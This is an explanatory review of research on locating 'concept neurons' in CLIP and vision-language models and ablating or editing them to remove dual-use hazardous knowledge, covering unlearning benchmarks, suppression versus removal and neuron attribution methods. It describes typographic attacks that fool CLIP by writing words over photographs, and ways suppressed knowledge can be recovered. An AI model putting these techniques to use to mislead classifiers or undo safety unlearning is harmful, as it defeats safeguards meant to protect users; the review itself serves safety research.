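# Using concept neurons to find and remove dual-use knowledge in multimodal models

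## What concept neurons are and why they might help remove hazardous knowledge

A concept neuron is a single unit inside an AI model that responds to one concept in more than one kind of data, such as both pictures of a thing and its written name. They occur in multimodal models, which take in or produce several kinds of data, or modalities, such as text, images and sound. The best-known examples come from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions.

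Large models also acquire dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm. Developers would like to remove the harmful part from a trained model without training a new one. This is harder in multimodal models, because a user may reach the same knowledge by typing a word or uploading a photograph, and blocking one route may leave the other open. If one small set of concept neurons responds to both the word and the photograph, switching off that set might block both routes at once.

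### What a neuron adds to the output

Current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the stream as a shared channel whose state at any depth equals the original input plus everything that earlier components have added. Some of those components are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. The others are feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain the neurons relevant to the proposal.

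Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = f(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i)$$

Here **x** is the token's state when it arrives at the layer. The vector **k**ᵢ holds the input weights of neuron *i*, and its product with **x** measures how well the state matches the pattern that the neuron detects. A simple non-linear function *f* turns that product into the activation *m*ᵢ, which changes with every input, while the output vector **v**ᵢ stays fixed after training. The layer multiplies each output vector by its activation, sums the results and adds the total to **x**. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that many recent models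 use a gated variant with an extra weight matrix. The gate changes how each activation is computed, but the layer still combines the output vectors in the same way.

This additive form makes neurons easy to experiment on. Setting *m*ᵢ to zero, which researchers call ablation, removes exactly one term from the sum. The other neurons in the layer keep their activations, and any further change in the model's behaviour comes from later layers, which now receive a different state. A model has too many neurons to test every combination, so researchers usually start by giving each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributed to a given output, and then ablate the highest-scoring neurons.

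Geva and colleagues tested whether single output vectors mean anything by computing which words each vector makes more likely and asking graduate students to look for patterns among the top 30. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the students could assign about 37% of these words to a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors. One vector, for example, favoured words for food and drink. Changing a few neurons can also shift the model's behaviour considerably. Raising the activations of only ten neurons cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

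A long-standing worry about analyzing individual neurons is that networks can represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for using sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that split a model's activations into many features, each of them rarely active. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Neurons are therefore a reasonable place to start, though the concept a developer wants to remove may not have neurons of its own.

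### Where pictures meet words

A neuron can respond to both a photograph and a typed word only if both reach it, which depends on how the model takes in images. In the usual design, a separate, pretrained image encoder converts the picture into a set of vectors. A small connector, or projector, maps these vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens. Picture tokens and word tokens then pass through the same layers.

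The other design has no encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes both designs in one family of open models. The versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters use an image encoder with 550 million parameters and frozen weights. The 12-billion-parameter version, announced in June in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026), instead cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and turns each patch into a token with a single matrix multiplication.

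In the encoder design, neurons inside the encoder never receive typed text. They may respond to a photograph of a written word, but any neuron that responds to both photographs and typed words must be in the language model. In Gemma 4 12B, every feed-forward layer processes both.

Pictures and words do not necessarily mix from the start, however. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave Gemma 4 12B the same 797 photographs with no caption, with the right caption and with wrong ones. The internal representation of the image tokens hardly changed with the caption until layer 12 of 48, after which it changed quickly. They also processed text, image and sound separately through the early layers and merged them afterwards. On 1,142 questions written to require both the picture and the sound, the model did as well as when it processed everything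 together. The early layers therefore behave like an encoder that the model has learned. But these results concern how information passes between tokens, and an early neuron could still fire for a picture in one input and a word in another.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) provides some evidence on where vision-language models, which read images and text and answer in text, represent the picture and word forms of a concept similarly. For each concept, the study derived one direction in the model's internal state from pictures and another from words. At layer 13, the word direction closest to a picture direction belonged to the same concept in only 4% of cases, compared with 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53. A direction combines many neurons, so these results do not establish that individual neurons are shared between the two forms, but they suggest looking for such neurons in the later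 layers.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge

Dual-use knowledge is rarely separate from benign knowledge. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a set of tests for unlearning, defines a dual-use concept as a high-level capability or idea that people can apply for good or harm depending on context. One of its examples is chemical synthesis, which can be used to make both medicines and weapons. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous and benign tasks of this kind share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning, and training that reduces performance on the hazardous tasks tends to reduce it on the benign ones too.

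Most experiments measure such knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues built with academics and technical consultants (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The published version contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25% on average. Every question is in text, so a model could fall to 25% on WMDP and still give a hazardous answer about a photograph.

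The questions also test hazardous knowledge only indirectly. A public list of weapon-making facts would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues chose questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and filtered out sensitive and export-controlled material. In their interpretation, a model with a low score probably lacks what a malicious user would need, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

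Some of the questions are not hazardous at all. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters went through a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. The model in that study began at 58%. Had it lost all the dangerous knowledge and kept the rest, it should have ended near 30%:

$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30$$

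So a fall all the way to 25%, which looks like the perfect result, may mean that some harmless knowledge went too.

### Suppression and removal

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The developer specifies a forget set, the data the model should unlearn, and usually a retain set, the data on which it should perform as before. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) formalise the ideal result as a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. Their survey sorts unlearning methods by whether they are meant to remove the knowledge or only suppress it. Suppressed knowledge stays in the model but does not appear in its answers to ordinary questions.

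*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) is a clear case of suppression. It trains a model to give hazardous answers when a special marker precedes the reply and to refuse when the marker is absent. The operator controls the marker, and ordinary users cannot insert it. The model keeps all the knowledge by design. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and checks each question against written refusal rules. The system refused more than 93% of the questions in each part of WMDP and under 4% of those in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. To an ordinary user this would look like successful unlearning, but the underlying model still has all its knowledge.

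For the purpose of judging concept neurons, knowledge counts as removed when no test tried can recover it from the model. This standard is provisional, since someone may devise a better test. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) defines removal more strictly, as eliminating the influence of particular training data, typically by retraining without them. Under that definition, nobody can remove a general concept, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, because the model learned it from patterns across many documents. Concept neurons are supposed to represent general concepts, so the proposal to use them for removal makes sense only under the looser, test-based standard.

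Ablation deletes part of the network, but Ren and colleagues class methods that locate and prune parameters as suppression rather than removal. That seems right as a default, because the remaining neurons may hold the same knowledge in another form. Only attempts to recover the knowledge can show whether they do. In text-only models, supposedly unlearned knowledge has often come back.

### The proposal as a chain of claims

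For concept neurons to serve as a tool for removing hazardous knowledge, five things have to be true:

1. Some neurons respond to the same concept in pictures and in words.
2. These neurons cause the model's use of the concept, and do not merely become active alongside it.
3. The hazardous knowledge depends on them.
4. Switching them off spares legitimate uses of the concept.
5. No separate route to the knowledge remains in another modality.

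A centrifuge separates materials by spinning them. Hospitals use centrifuges to separate blood, and industrial ones enrich uranium for reactor fuel or weapons. Suppose a vision-language model has a neuron that fires for both a photograph of a centrifuge and the typed word. If switching off the neuron left the model unable to name the machine in the photograph or say what the word means, that would be good evidence that both abilities depend on the same neuron.

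Switching off a neuron that responds to centrifuges would not show that the model had lost the ability to explain how to build or misuse one. Building a centrifuge requires engineering facts and an order of steps, which the model may store in quite different neurons from those it uses to recognise the machine. A user might still elicit this knowledge with a description that never uses the word "centrifuge". Meanwhile, a laboratory technician who uploads a photograph of a hospital centrifuge and asks about a warning light needs the neuron that was switched off. The intervention could therefore impair legitimate uses while leaving hazardous knowledge accessible.

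Blocking recognition of the centrifuge might also block retrieval of the procedure, if the model has to recognise the machine before it can retrieve anything about it. This could well hold for questions that name or show the machine. But if the engineering facts are still in the network and another wording brings them out, the ablation has suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

Earlier work on factual knowledge gives some reason for caution. *Darkness Visible* (2026) re-examined "knowledge neurons", units in BERT, an older language model, that researchers had linked to particular facts. The study found that such neurons in GPT-2 direct the flow of processing and do not store the facts, so a neuron can matter to an answer without containing the answer's content. The remaining neurons, about 3,040, carry content in an entangled form and are hard to interpret individually. GPT-2 is small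 and old, and newer models may differ.

Only multimodal models raise the question of whether knowledge removed from one route can still be reached through another modality. Knowledge has cross-modal redundancy when it is accessible through separate parts of a model for different modalities. An ablation that targets shared neurons would miss whatever is not shared. This difficulty affects other unlearning methods too. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) treats the choice between text and images as one to make for each example, because some unwanted behaviour depends on visual evidence that a caption leaves out.

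A renewed search in December 2026 found no published experiment that tests the whole chain on hazardous technical knowledge in a multimodal model, though several come close. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) locates the parameters behind hazardous capabilities and then unlearns them, treating biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as separate targets and reserving a fifth of the questions in each for the final test. But it measures hazard with WMDP, a text-only benchmark, so it has no results on images. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) examines whether unlearning carries over between modalities in vision-language models, but it scores responses to harmful requests, which tests a model's behavior more than its knowledge. The closest work on neurons is *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026). It ranks a language model's neurons by how much they contribute when a name, an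 image or both together call up the same knowledge, then measures how much the top-ranked sets overlap. It covers only knowledge about named entities, not hazardous techniques.

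## Neurons in CLIP that respond to a thing and to its written name

The best-known precedent for concept neurons comes from neuroscience. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used electrodes deep in the brain to record single neurons while people looked at pictures. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to the letters of her name. Her face and her written name look almost nothing alike, so the neuron seemed to respond to the person rather than to a visual pattern.

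*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described units in CLIP that behave in much the same way. CLIP has two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings, while mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. CLIP can then classify photographs without further training. A user writes candidate labels, and CLIP picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and it is the usual test of whether a concept has been removed from CLIP.

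### Finding the Spider-Man neuron

Goh and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to work out what a neuron responds to. They searched a large dataset for the images that activated it most strongly. They rendered English words as pictures and noted which words activated it most. They also used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. This tends to produce a muddled image when a neuron responds to several kinds of picture, so they added a term that steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text.

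The Spider-Man neuron, found by looking at dataset examples, is in the second-to-last layer of a mid-sized CLIP image encoder. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings, spider-themed icons, and images of the word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

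Such neurons can be very selective at high activations. Goh and colleagues hand-labelled about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Over 90% of the images that drove it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. At lower activations it also fired for associates such as Mike Pence. Another neuron responds to piggy banks and to the words "price" and "cheap". In a sample of 50 neurons from the same kind of layer, the researchers judged 76% interpretable and another 18% responsive to several unrelated but recognisable things. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one.

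For these reasons Goh and colleagues were wary of the term "concept neuron", which they thought might encourage people to read too much into the units. They compared the units to topics instead. This is a problem for removing a single concept, because switching off a neuron that covers a topic would also affect everything else in the topic.

### The written name is a picture

All of these neurons are in CLIP's image encoder, so the Spider-Man neuron responds to the word "spider" only when the word appears in an image. CLIP processes typed text in a separate encoder, so no neuron can respond to both a photograph and typed text.

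Researchers can still use the response to pictured words to check whether these neurons affect CLIP's output. In one test, Goh and colleagues gave the image encoder a blank picture and artificially raised the activation of a neuron linked to an emotion, which increased CLIP's score for the corresponding emotion word. This is direct evidence that the neuron influences how CLIP matches images to text. To show that CLIP also needs the neuron, researchers would have to switch it off and see the match fail.

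The better-known evidence is the typographic attack. When the researchers put a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. It gave iPod a probability of 95.5% and meerkat 0.2% for a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times. This is probably because the word activates some of the same neurons as the object, so later parts of the model cannot distinguish the object from its name.

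Some of the attacks came directly from inspecting neurons. One neuron responds both to waste containers and to the word "trash". Writing "trash" over 1,000 photographs made CLIP classify 95.4% of them as waste containers, although the letters changed less than 8% of the pixels. Adding dollar signs made CLIP classify only 36.4% of photographs as piggy banks. So knowing what a neuron responds to helped predict the model's behavior, but with uneven success. These attacks are weaker evidence about single neurons than ablation would be, because a written word changes the activations of many neurons.

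More recent models make the same mistake. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed models the names of colours printed in ink of a different colour, as in the Stroop test from psychology. CLIP identified the word in 97.8% of the images but the ink colour in only about 20%. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type, scored 100% on the word and 5–6% on the ink. When the letters were scrambled into a nonword, CLIP gave the right ink colour about 78% of the time. So most of the interference comes from the word's meaning rather than from the presence of letters.

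However, the picture and the word take different paths through the network. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that in versions of CLIP with a transformer image encoder, some attention heads deal overwhelmingly with rendered text and others with objects. They then made the text heads ignore the image patches. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of typographic attacks, this improved object recognition by up to 46.9%, while reducing performance on ordinary images by about 1% or less. *Dyslexify* (2025) achieved a similar defence by setting the output of such heads to zero.

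Goh and colleagues worked mainly on an older, convolutional image encoder, so the two sets of results describe different networks. Together, they suggest that CLIP processes written words and objects in an image along partly separate routes that merge late in the network. An intervention on these routes can block one and spare the other. But it would be far too broad for removing a single concept, because the text heads handle every written word, not just the name of one hazardous thing.

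### Features that images and captions share

In CLIP, photographs and typed text can be compared only through their embeddings. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to make this comparison. It tries to explain why images and captions end up in separate regions of the embedding space even though CLIP learns to place matching pairs close together. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. Ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the embeddings also tend to find features that are active only for images or only for captions.

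Dhimoïla and colleagues started from the assumption that a concept which images and text really share should be equally strong in both, on average. If *z*ₖ is the activation of feature *k*, then for a shared feature

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\left[z_k^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\left[z_k^2\right]$$

They built this into the autoencoder by adding a small term to its training objective that rewards activating the same features for an image and its caption. Such a reward could create shared features that do not exist in the data, so they tested it on synthetic data for which they knew the right answer. Where shared concepts took the same form in both modalities, the ordinary autoencoder recovered their patterns of use with an accuracy of 0.29 and the new one with 0.52. Where they did not, both scored about 0.82, so the extra term did no apparent harm.

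They then trained both kinds of autoencoder on a million embeddings from each of six models (two versions each of CLIP, its open reproduction OpenCLIP, and SigLIP). With the new autoencoder, the shared features, which represented things like colours, objects and actions, explained between 1.5 and 16.6 times as much of the match between images and captions as the single-modality features did. The single-modality features captured patterns such as bad cropping in photographs or names in text, and they accounted for the modality gap. Deleting them closed the gap, and five of the models remained about as good at finding the right image for a caption, with a measured loss of 0.021 or less. The smaller CLIP model had a loss of 0.125.

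This is encouraging for removal because it suggests that what CLIP's image and text embeddings have in common about an object is concentrated in features that could be targeted together. However, the evidence has several limitations. The result depends on the autoencoder, since with the ordinary kind, single-modality features explained more of the match than shared ones in two of the six models. The new autoencoder reproduced only 74% to 89% of the variation in the embeddings, and a concept could remain in the rest. Each feature is also a direction in the final embedding, not a neuron, so it does not show whether the two encoders build the concept from one set of neurons or several. Finally, the experiments deleted single-modality features, whereas removing a concept would mean deleting shared ones.

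### Three ways to remove a concept

Several groups have tried to remove concepts from CLIP without looking for individual neurons. Their methods act on the weights of both encoders, the image embedding after the last layer, or the mixture of concepts within each picture.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPErase*, retrained both encoders with an objective made of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

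The forgetting term lowers the similarity between the images in the forget set and their captions. The retention term repeats CLIP's original training on the retain set, and the consistency term penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on that set. The weights λ balance the three terms.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, accuracy on the forgotten classes fell from 86.1% to 0%, while accuracy on the rest rose from 72.9% to 91.0%. The retention term amounts to extra training on CIFAR-100, which probably accounts for most of this gain and hides whatever damage the forgetting did. With the forgetting term alone, accuracy on the other classes fell to 64.1%. CLIP also got worse on Flickr30K, a set of everyday photographs with captions. For captions outside the forget set, the right photograph appeared among CLIP's top ten 60.7% of the time before unlearning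 and 50.4% afterwards.

Yang and colleagues also used the altered text encoder in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP to process prompts. When prompts mentioned apples, an object detector found them in 2% of the generated pictures, down from 100%. For bicycles, the rate fell from 90% to 8%. The edit therefore also affected a task that starts from typed text. In their examples, the method could also remove the fruit while keeping Apple's products.

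Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, used no training at all. They took the text embeddings of the class names to be forgotten and removed those directions from every image embedding. If the columns of *T*_f are the embeddings of the forgotten names, the basic operation multiplies each image embedding by

$$P = I - T_f \left(T_f^{\top} T_f\right)^{-1} T_f^{\top}$$

After this step, an image embedding has zero similarity to every forgotten name, so CLIP will almost never choose one of those names. The near-zero accuracy follows from that zero similarity and is little evidence of what the encoder can still recognise.

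The basic projection also removes anything that the remaining classes share with the forgotten ones. Mishra and colleagues therefore used a softer version that trades three aims against each other: shrinking the forgotten directions, leaving the retained names alone, and changing the embedding as little as possible. With *T*_r for the retained names, the solution is

$$W = \left(I + \mu T_r T_r^{\top}\right)\left(I + \lambda T_f T_f^{\top} + \mu T_r T_r^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

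Forgetting gets stronger as λ increases, and protection gets stronger as μ increases. For any finite λ this matrix has an inverse, so it shrinks the information about the forgotten classes without deleting it, which counts as suppression in the terms used here.

Removing classes reduced accuracy on the remaining ones more when the classes were similar. When Mishra and colleagues removed 40% of the classes in Caltech101, a dataset of assorted objects, accuracy on the rest fell by less than one percentage point. Removing 40% of the breeds in a dog dataset reduced it by about ten points, and removing 50 bird species reduced accuracy on the remaining species by a third. Dual-use equipment is probably closer to the dogs and birds, since the harmful and ordinary versions of an instrument can look very similar.

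Neither method deals with the fact that most pictures contain more than one thing. Unlearning a photograph of an airplane may also weaken what the model can do with sky and runways. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, addressed this by first splitting each image into concepts. A multimodal language model lists the objects, attributes and settings in the forget set, and CLIP's text encoder turns each one into an embedding. The method then approximates the image embedding **z** as a weighted sum of these concept embeddings, the columns of *C*, with no negative weights and as few non-zero ones as possible:

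$$\mathbf{w}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{w} \ge 0} \; \lVert C\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{z} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert_1$$

Setting the weights of the target and its synonyms to zero leaves an embedding that contains only the surroundings. ICED retrains the image encoder to bring its output closer to this embedding. The training loss also includes a forgetting term and a term that preserves performance on the retain set.

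When Lin and colleagues removed airplanes, accuracy on airplanes fell from 54.1% to 1.2%. Accuracy on the other classes in the same dataset rose, as it did with CLIPErase. Results on datasets that played no part in the unlearning are more telling. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.7% on photographs of food and from 53.8% to 52.0% on ImageNet, a large general collection. The forgetting term alone cut accuracy on the retained classes from 66.6% to 40.5%, so the two preserving terms prevented much of this loss. However, these figures concern other classes of picture. The method's main selling point is what it preserves within the same picture, and Lin and colleagues support that with examples of concept weights.

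| Method | What it removed | Accuracy on the target (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPErase | Classes from CIFAR-100 | 86.1 → 0.0 | 72.9 → 91.0 |
| CLIPErase | Concepts from Conceptual 12M, a set of web images | 96.2 → 0.7 | 93.6 → 97.1 |
| Projection | 40% of assorted objects | 83.8 → 0.0 | 95.1 → 94.4 |
| Projection | 40% of dog breeds | 80.4 → 0.0 | 60.2 → 50.3 |
| Projection | 50 bird species | 40.9 → 0.0 | 38.5 → 25.6 |
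| ICED | Airplanes | 54.1 → 1.2 | 66.6 → 74.6 |
| ICED | Box turtles | 68.0 → 1.2 | 48.7 → 50.7 |

The rows are not a ranking, because the datasets, the number of forgotten classes and the versions of CLIP all differ.

### What matching images to labels can test

A score near zero in these experiments means that CLIP no longer connects a picture with its name, but the image encoder may still distinguish the object from others. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, tested this in ordinary image classifiers by training a new linear classifier on the features of a model that had supposedly forgotten some classes. They also tested models retrained from scratch without pictures of those classes. In one such model, trained on CIFAR-100, the new classifier recognised 75.5% of the images from the forgotten classes, compared with 4.6% when it used the features of an untrained network.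 The new classifier recovered more of the forgotten classes when the original model was more accurate.

This is a serious difficulty for removing visual concepts, because retraining without the forget set is the usual ideal for unlearning. A good image encoder seems to learn features general enough to separate things it has never seen. Cai and colleagues also explain that projections leave traces because information about a forgotten class remains in the directions that the projection keeps. They propose disguising the features of each forgotten class as those of a remaining class, and new classifiers then rarely recognised the forgotten classes. But this method edits only the features that a service releases and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Their test is also limited because whoever trains the new classifier has to supply labelled pictures of the forgotten class. The test shows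 that the features still distinguish the class, but not that the model still associates it with a name.

Weapons are the closest these experiments come to a hazardous concept. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) changed one layer of CLIP to remove seven classes, including rifles and revolvers. Accuracy on each target fell to 0.0%, and accuracy on the other classes dropped by between 0.03% and 2.03%. However, recognising a rifle is hardly dangerous knowledge, because anyone who uploads a picture of one probably knows what it is.

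CLIP holds some knowledge beyond what things look like. Goh and colleagues found that the Spider-Man neuron also responds to the hero's secret identity, Peter Parker. Label matching can test for associations like this, but not for technical knowledge such as how a process works, which quantities it needs or what order the steps come in. CLIP outputs a similarity score rather than text, so it can't explain a procedure even if its embeddings contain traces of one.

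Removing a concept from CLIP could still affect a vision-language model that uses CLIP as its image encoder. If the encoder no longer distinguished centrifuges from other machines, the language model would have less information for identifying one in a user's photograph. An edit applied after the encoder's last layer would have no effect if the language model takes its input from an earlier layer. Changing the image encoder also cannot stop the language model from answering typed questions about centrifuges.

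## Neurons in language models that respond to both pictures and words

In a vision-language model, unlike in CLIP, one neuron could respond to both a photograph of a horse and the typed word "horse", because both pass through the same feed-forward layers. Researchers have searched for such neurons since 2023, mostly by having a model caption a picture and estimating how much each neuron contributed to one word of the caption.

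### Tracing a caption back to neurons

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. The model they studied combined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images. A single linear layer connected the two and was trained on captioned pictures while GPT-J's weights stayed fixed. Any GPT-J neuron that responds to pictures must therefore have acquired its role from text, which is indirect evidence that the model uses it for both pictures and words.

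The procedure has four steps:

1. The encoder splits the image into 196 patches, and the linear layer turns each patch into a vector that GPT-J processes like a token.
2. GPT-J continues the prompt "A picture of", and the researchers take the first noun in its caption.
3. They compute an attribution score for every neuron with respect to that noun.
4. They translate the output vectors of the highest-scoring neurons into words, then switch those neurons off and see what happens to the caption.

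The score of neuron *k* for noun *c* multiplies the neuron's value at an image patch, *z*ₖ, by a gradient:

$$g_{k,c} = z_k \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_k} \approx y_c(z_k) - y_c(0)$$

Here *y*_c is the noun's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The gradient measures how quickly the logit rises as the neuron's value rises. Multiplying it by the value gives an estimate of how far the logit would fall if the researchers ablated the neuron. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every neuron, so the researchers don't have to test GPT-J's 458,752 feed-forward neurons one by one. The estimate is crude because it assumes that the logit changes linearly with the neuron's value. Even so, Arora and colleagues also use gradients to trace a language model's computations through its neurons.

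The tokens nearest to the linear layer's output vectors matched the image no better than the tokens nearest to random vectors did. So GPT-J itself, rather than the linear layer, translates pictures into words. Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of its 28. One neuron, in layer 14, responded to the parts of images that showed horses, and its output vector favoured words such as "horses", "ponies" and "racing".

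Schwettmann and colleagues then tested the effect of switching neurons off, which was missing for CLIP's neurons. Switching off as many as 6,400 random neurons hardly changed the probability of the caption's noun, but switching off the 6,400 with the highest scores cut it by 80% on average, and concepts disappeared from captions. This is good evidence that the neurons cause the model to name what is in a picture.

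However, 6,400 neurons are about 1.4% of the total, which is far from one neuron per concept. The neurons behind a single word are also mixed. For one picture, many of the top twenty promoted words about vehicles, while others promoted words about herds, valves or compost. The experiments used only pictures as input, so they did not show whether the horse neuron also fires for the typed word.

### From "cat" to "monkey"

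Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, found a way to score neurons without gradients. They used the fact that a language model computes the logit of each word *t* by comparing its final state with a fixed vector for that word, its output direction **u**ₜ. Because every neuron adds its own term to the final state, each neuron also adds its own term to the logit:

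$$s_{i,t} = m_i \, (\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_t)$$

The activation *m*ᵢ is measured at the last token before the model outputs the word, and **v**ᵢ is the neuron's output vector.

Suppose these vectors had only two numbers each, and the output direction of "church" were (1, 0.5). Neuron A has the output vector (0.4, 0.2) and an activation of 3. The match between its vector and the word is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so its score is 1.5. Neuron B has the output vector (0.1, −0.1) and an activation of 10. Its match is 0.05, so its score is 0.5. Neuron B fires more than three times as strongly as neuron A but contributes a third as much to "church". This is why picking neurons by activation alone works badly. When Pan and colleagues tried it, they mostly got neurons that promoted punctuation and fragments of words.

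The score measures a neuron's direct contribution but not its effects through later layers. This favours neurons near the end of the network, and Pan and colleagues did find theirs mostly in the higher layers. These late neurons may have little to do with vision. A neuron that fires just before a model outputs "church" would probably do so in a text-only conversation too. It would then respond to both pictures and words only because both lead the model to output the same word.

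Pan and colleagues tested the neurons they had identified in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two early vision-language models. For a photograph of a church in the snow, LLaVA's top neuron promoted "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", and the next promoted "religious" and "Catholic". To test how specific the neurons were, they took the top neuron for each of many pictures and compared its average score for ten related words with its average for ten random ones. In LLaVA, the average was 2.333 for related words and 0.014 for random ones. In InstructBLIP, it was 1.774 for related words and 0.008 for random ones.

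This gap is less impressive than it looks, because the related words were almost bound to score higher. They were the words that the neuron's output vector favours most, and the score already includes the match between that vector and the word. The test shows that each neuron promotes a narrow set of words, but not that it fires only for the right pictures.

Pan and colleagues took five pictures containing the same thing and counted how many of the top 100 neurons were common to all five. The share was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP, compared with mostly under 10% and under 30%, respectively, for neurons chosen by the gradient method. A concept does seem to have a stable core of neurons, but a developer who selected neurons from a single photograph would pick many that don't play the same role in other photographs.

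They also tried to change what the models say. Adding random noise to the output vectors of just five top neurons sometimes removed the corresponding word from a caption and sometimes turned the caption into gibberish, whereas the same noise in five random neurons had no effect. They then replaced the noise with a calculated change. To turn a source word, with output direction **u**₀, into a target word, with direction **u**₁, they adjusted each neuron's output vector to minimise

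$$m_i\,(\mathbf{v}'_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_0 - \mathbf{v}'_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_1) + \beta\,\lVert \mathbf{v}'_i - \mathbf{v}_i \rVert$$

The first part makes the neuron promote the target over the source. The second part keeps the new vector **v**′ᵢ close to the old one, with β setting how close.

After this edit, both models described a white cat in a tree as "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". An edit from "bird" to "cat", calculated from one beach photograph, also changed the caption of a bird standing in a puddle to describe a cat, and left the caption of a river scene unchanged. These are single examples, but they suggest that a small edit can carry over to new pictures of the same thing.

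The edit also seems to change only the name the model gives the animal. When the target word replacing "monkey" was "food", InstructBLIP produced "a white food sleeping in a tree", which suggests that it still recognised a sleeping animal. Such an edit would probably suppress hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

### Painting the object out

A neuron can score highly for "bear" because it responds to bears or because it helps produce captions in general. In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) tried to separate the two by comparing each photograph with a copy in which they had replaced the object with plausible background. Their first filter keeps neurons whose activation at an image token is much higher for the original than for the copy. The second keeps only those that also have a high gradient score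 for the object's name.

They tested the method on MiniGPT-4, another early vision-language model, with 90 photographs of 30 kinds of object. They added noise to the selected neurons and recorded how often the object's name disappeared from the caption and how often other objects' names remained in the captions of other pictures. The table gives averages over all objects and three levels of noise.

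| Method | Target object missing from caption | Other objects still named | Where the neurons were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 75% | 37% | Mostly earlier layers |
| Pan and colleagues | 37% | 74% | Mostly the final layer |
| Sato and Takagi | 77% | 70% | Middle to later layers |

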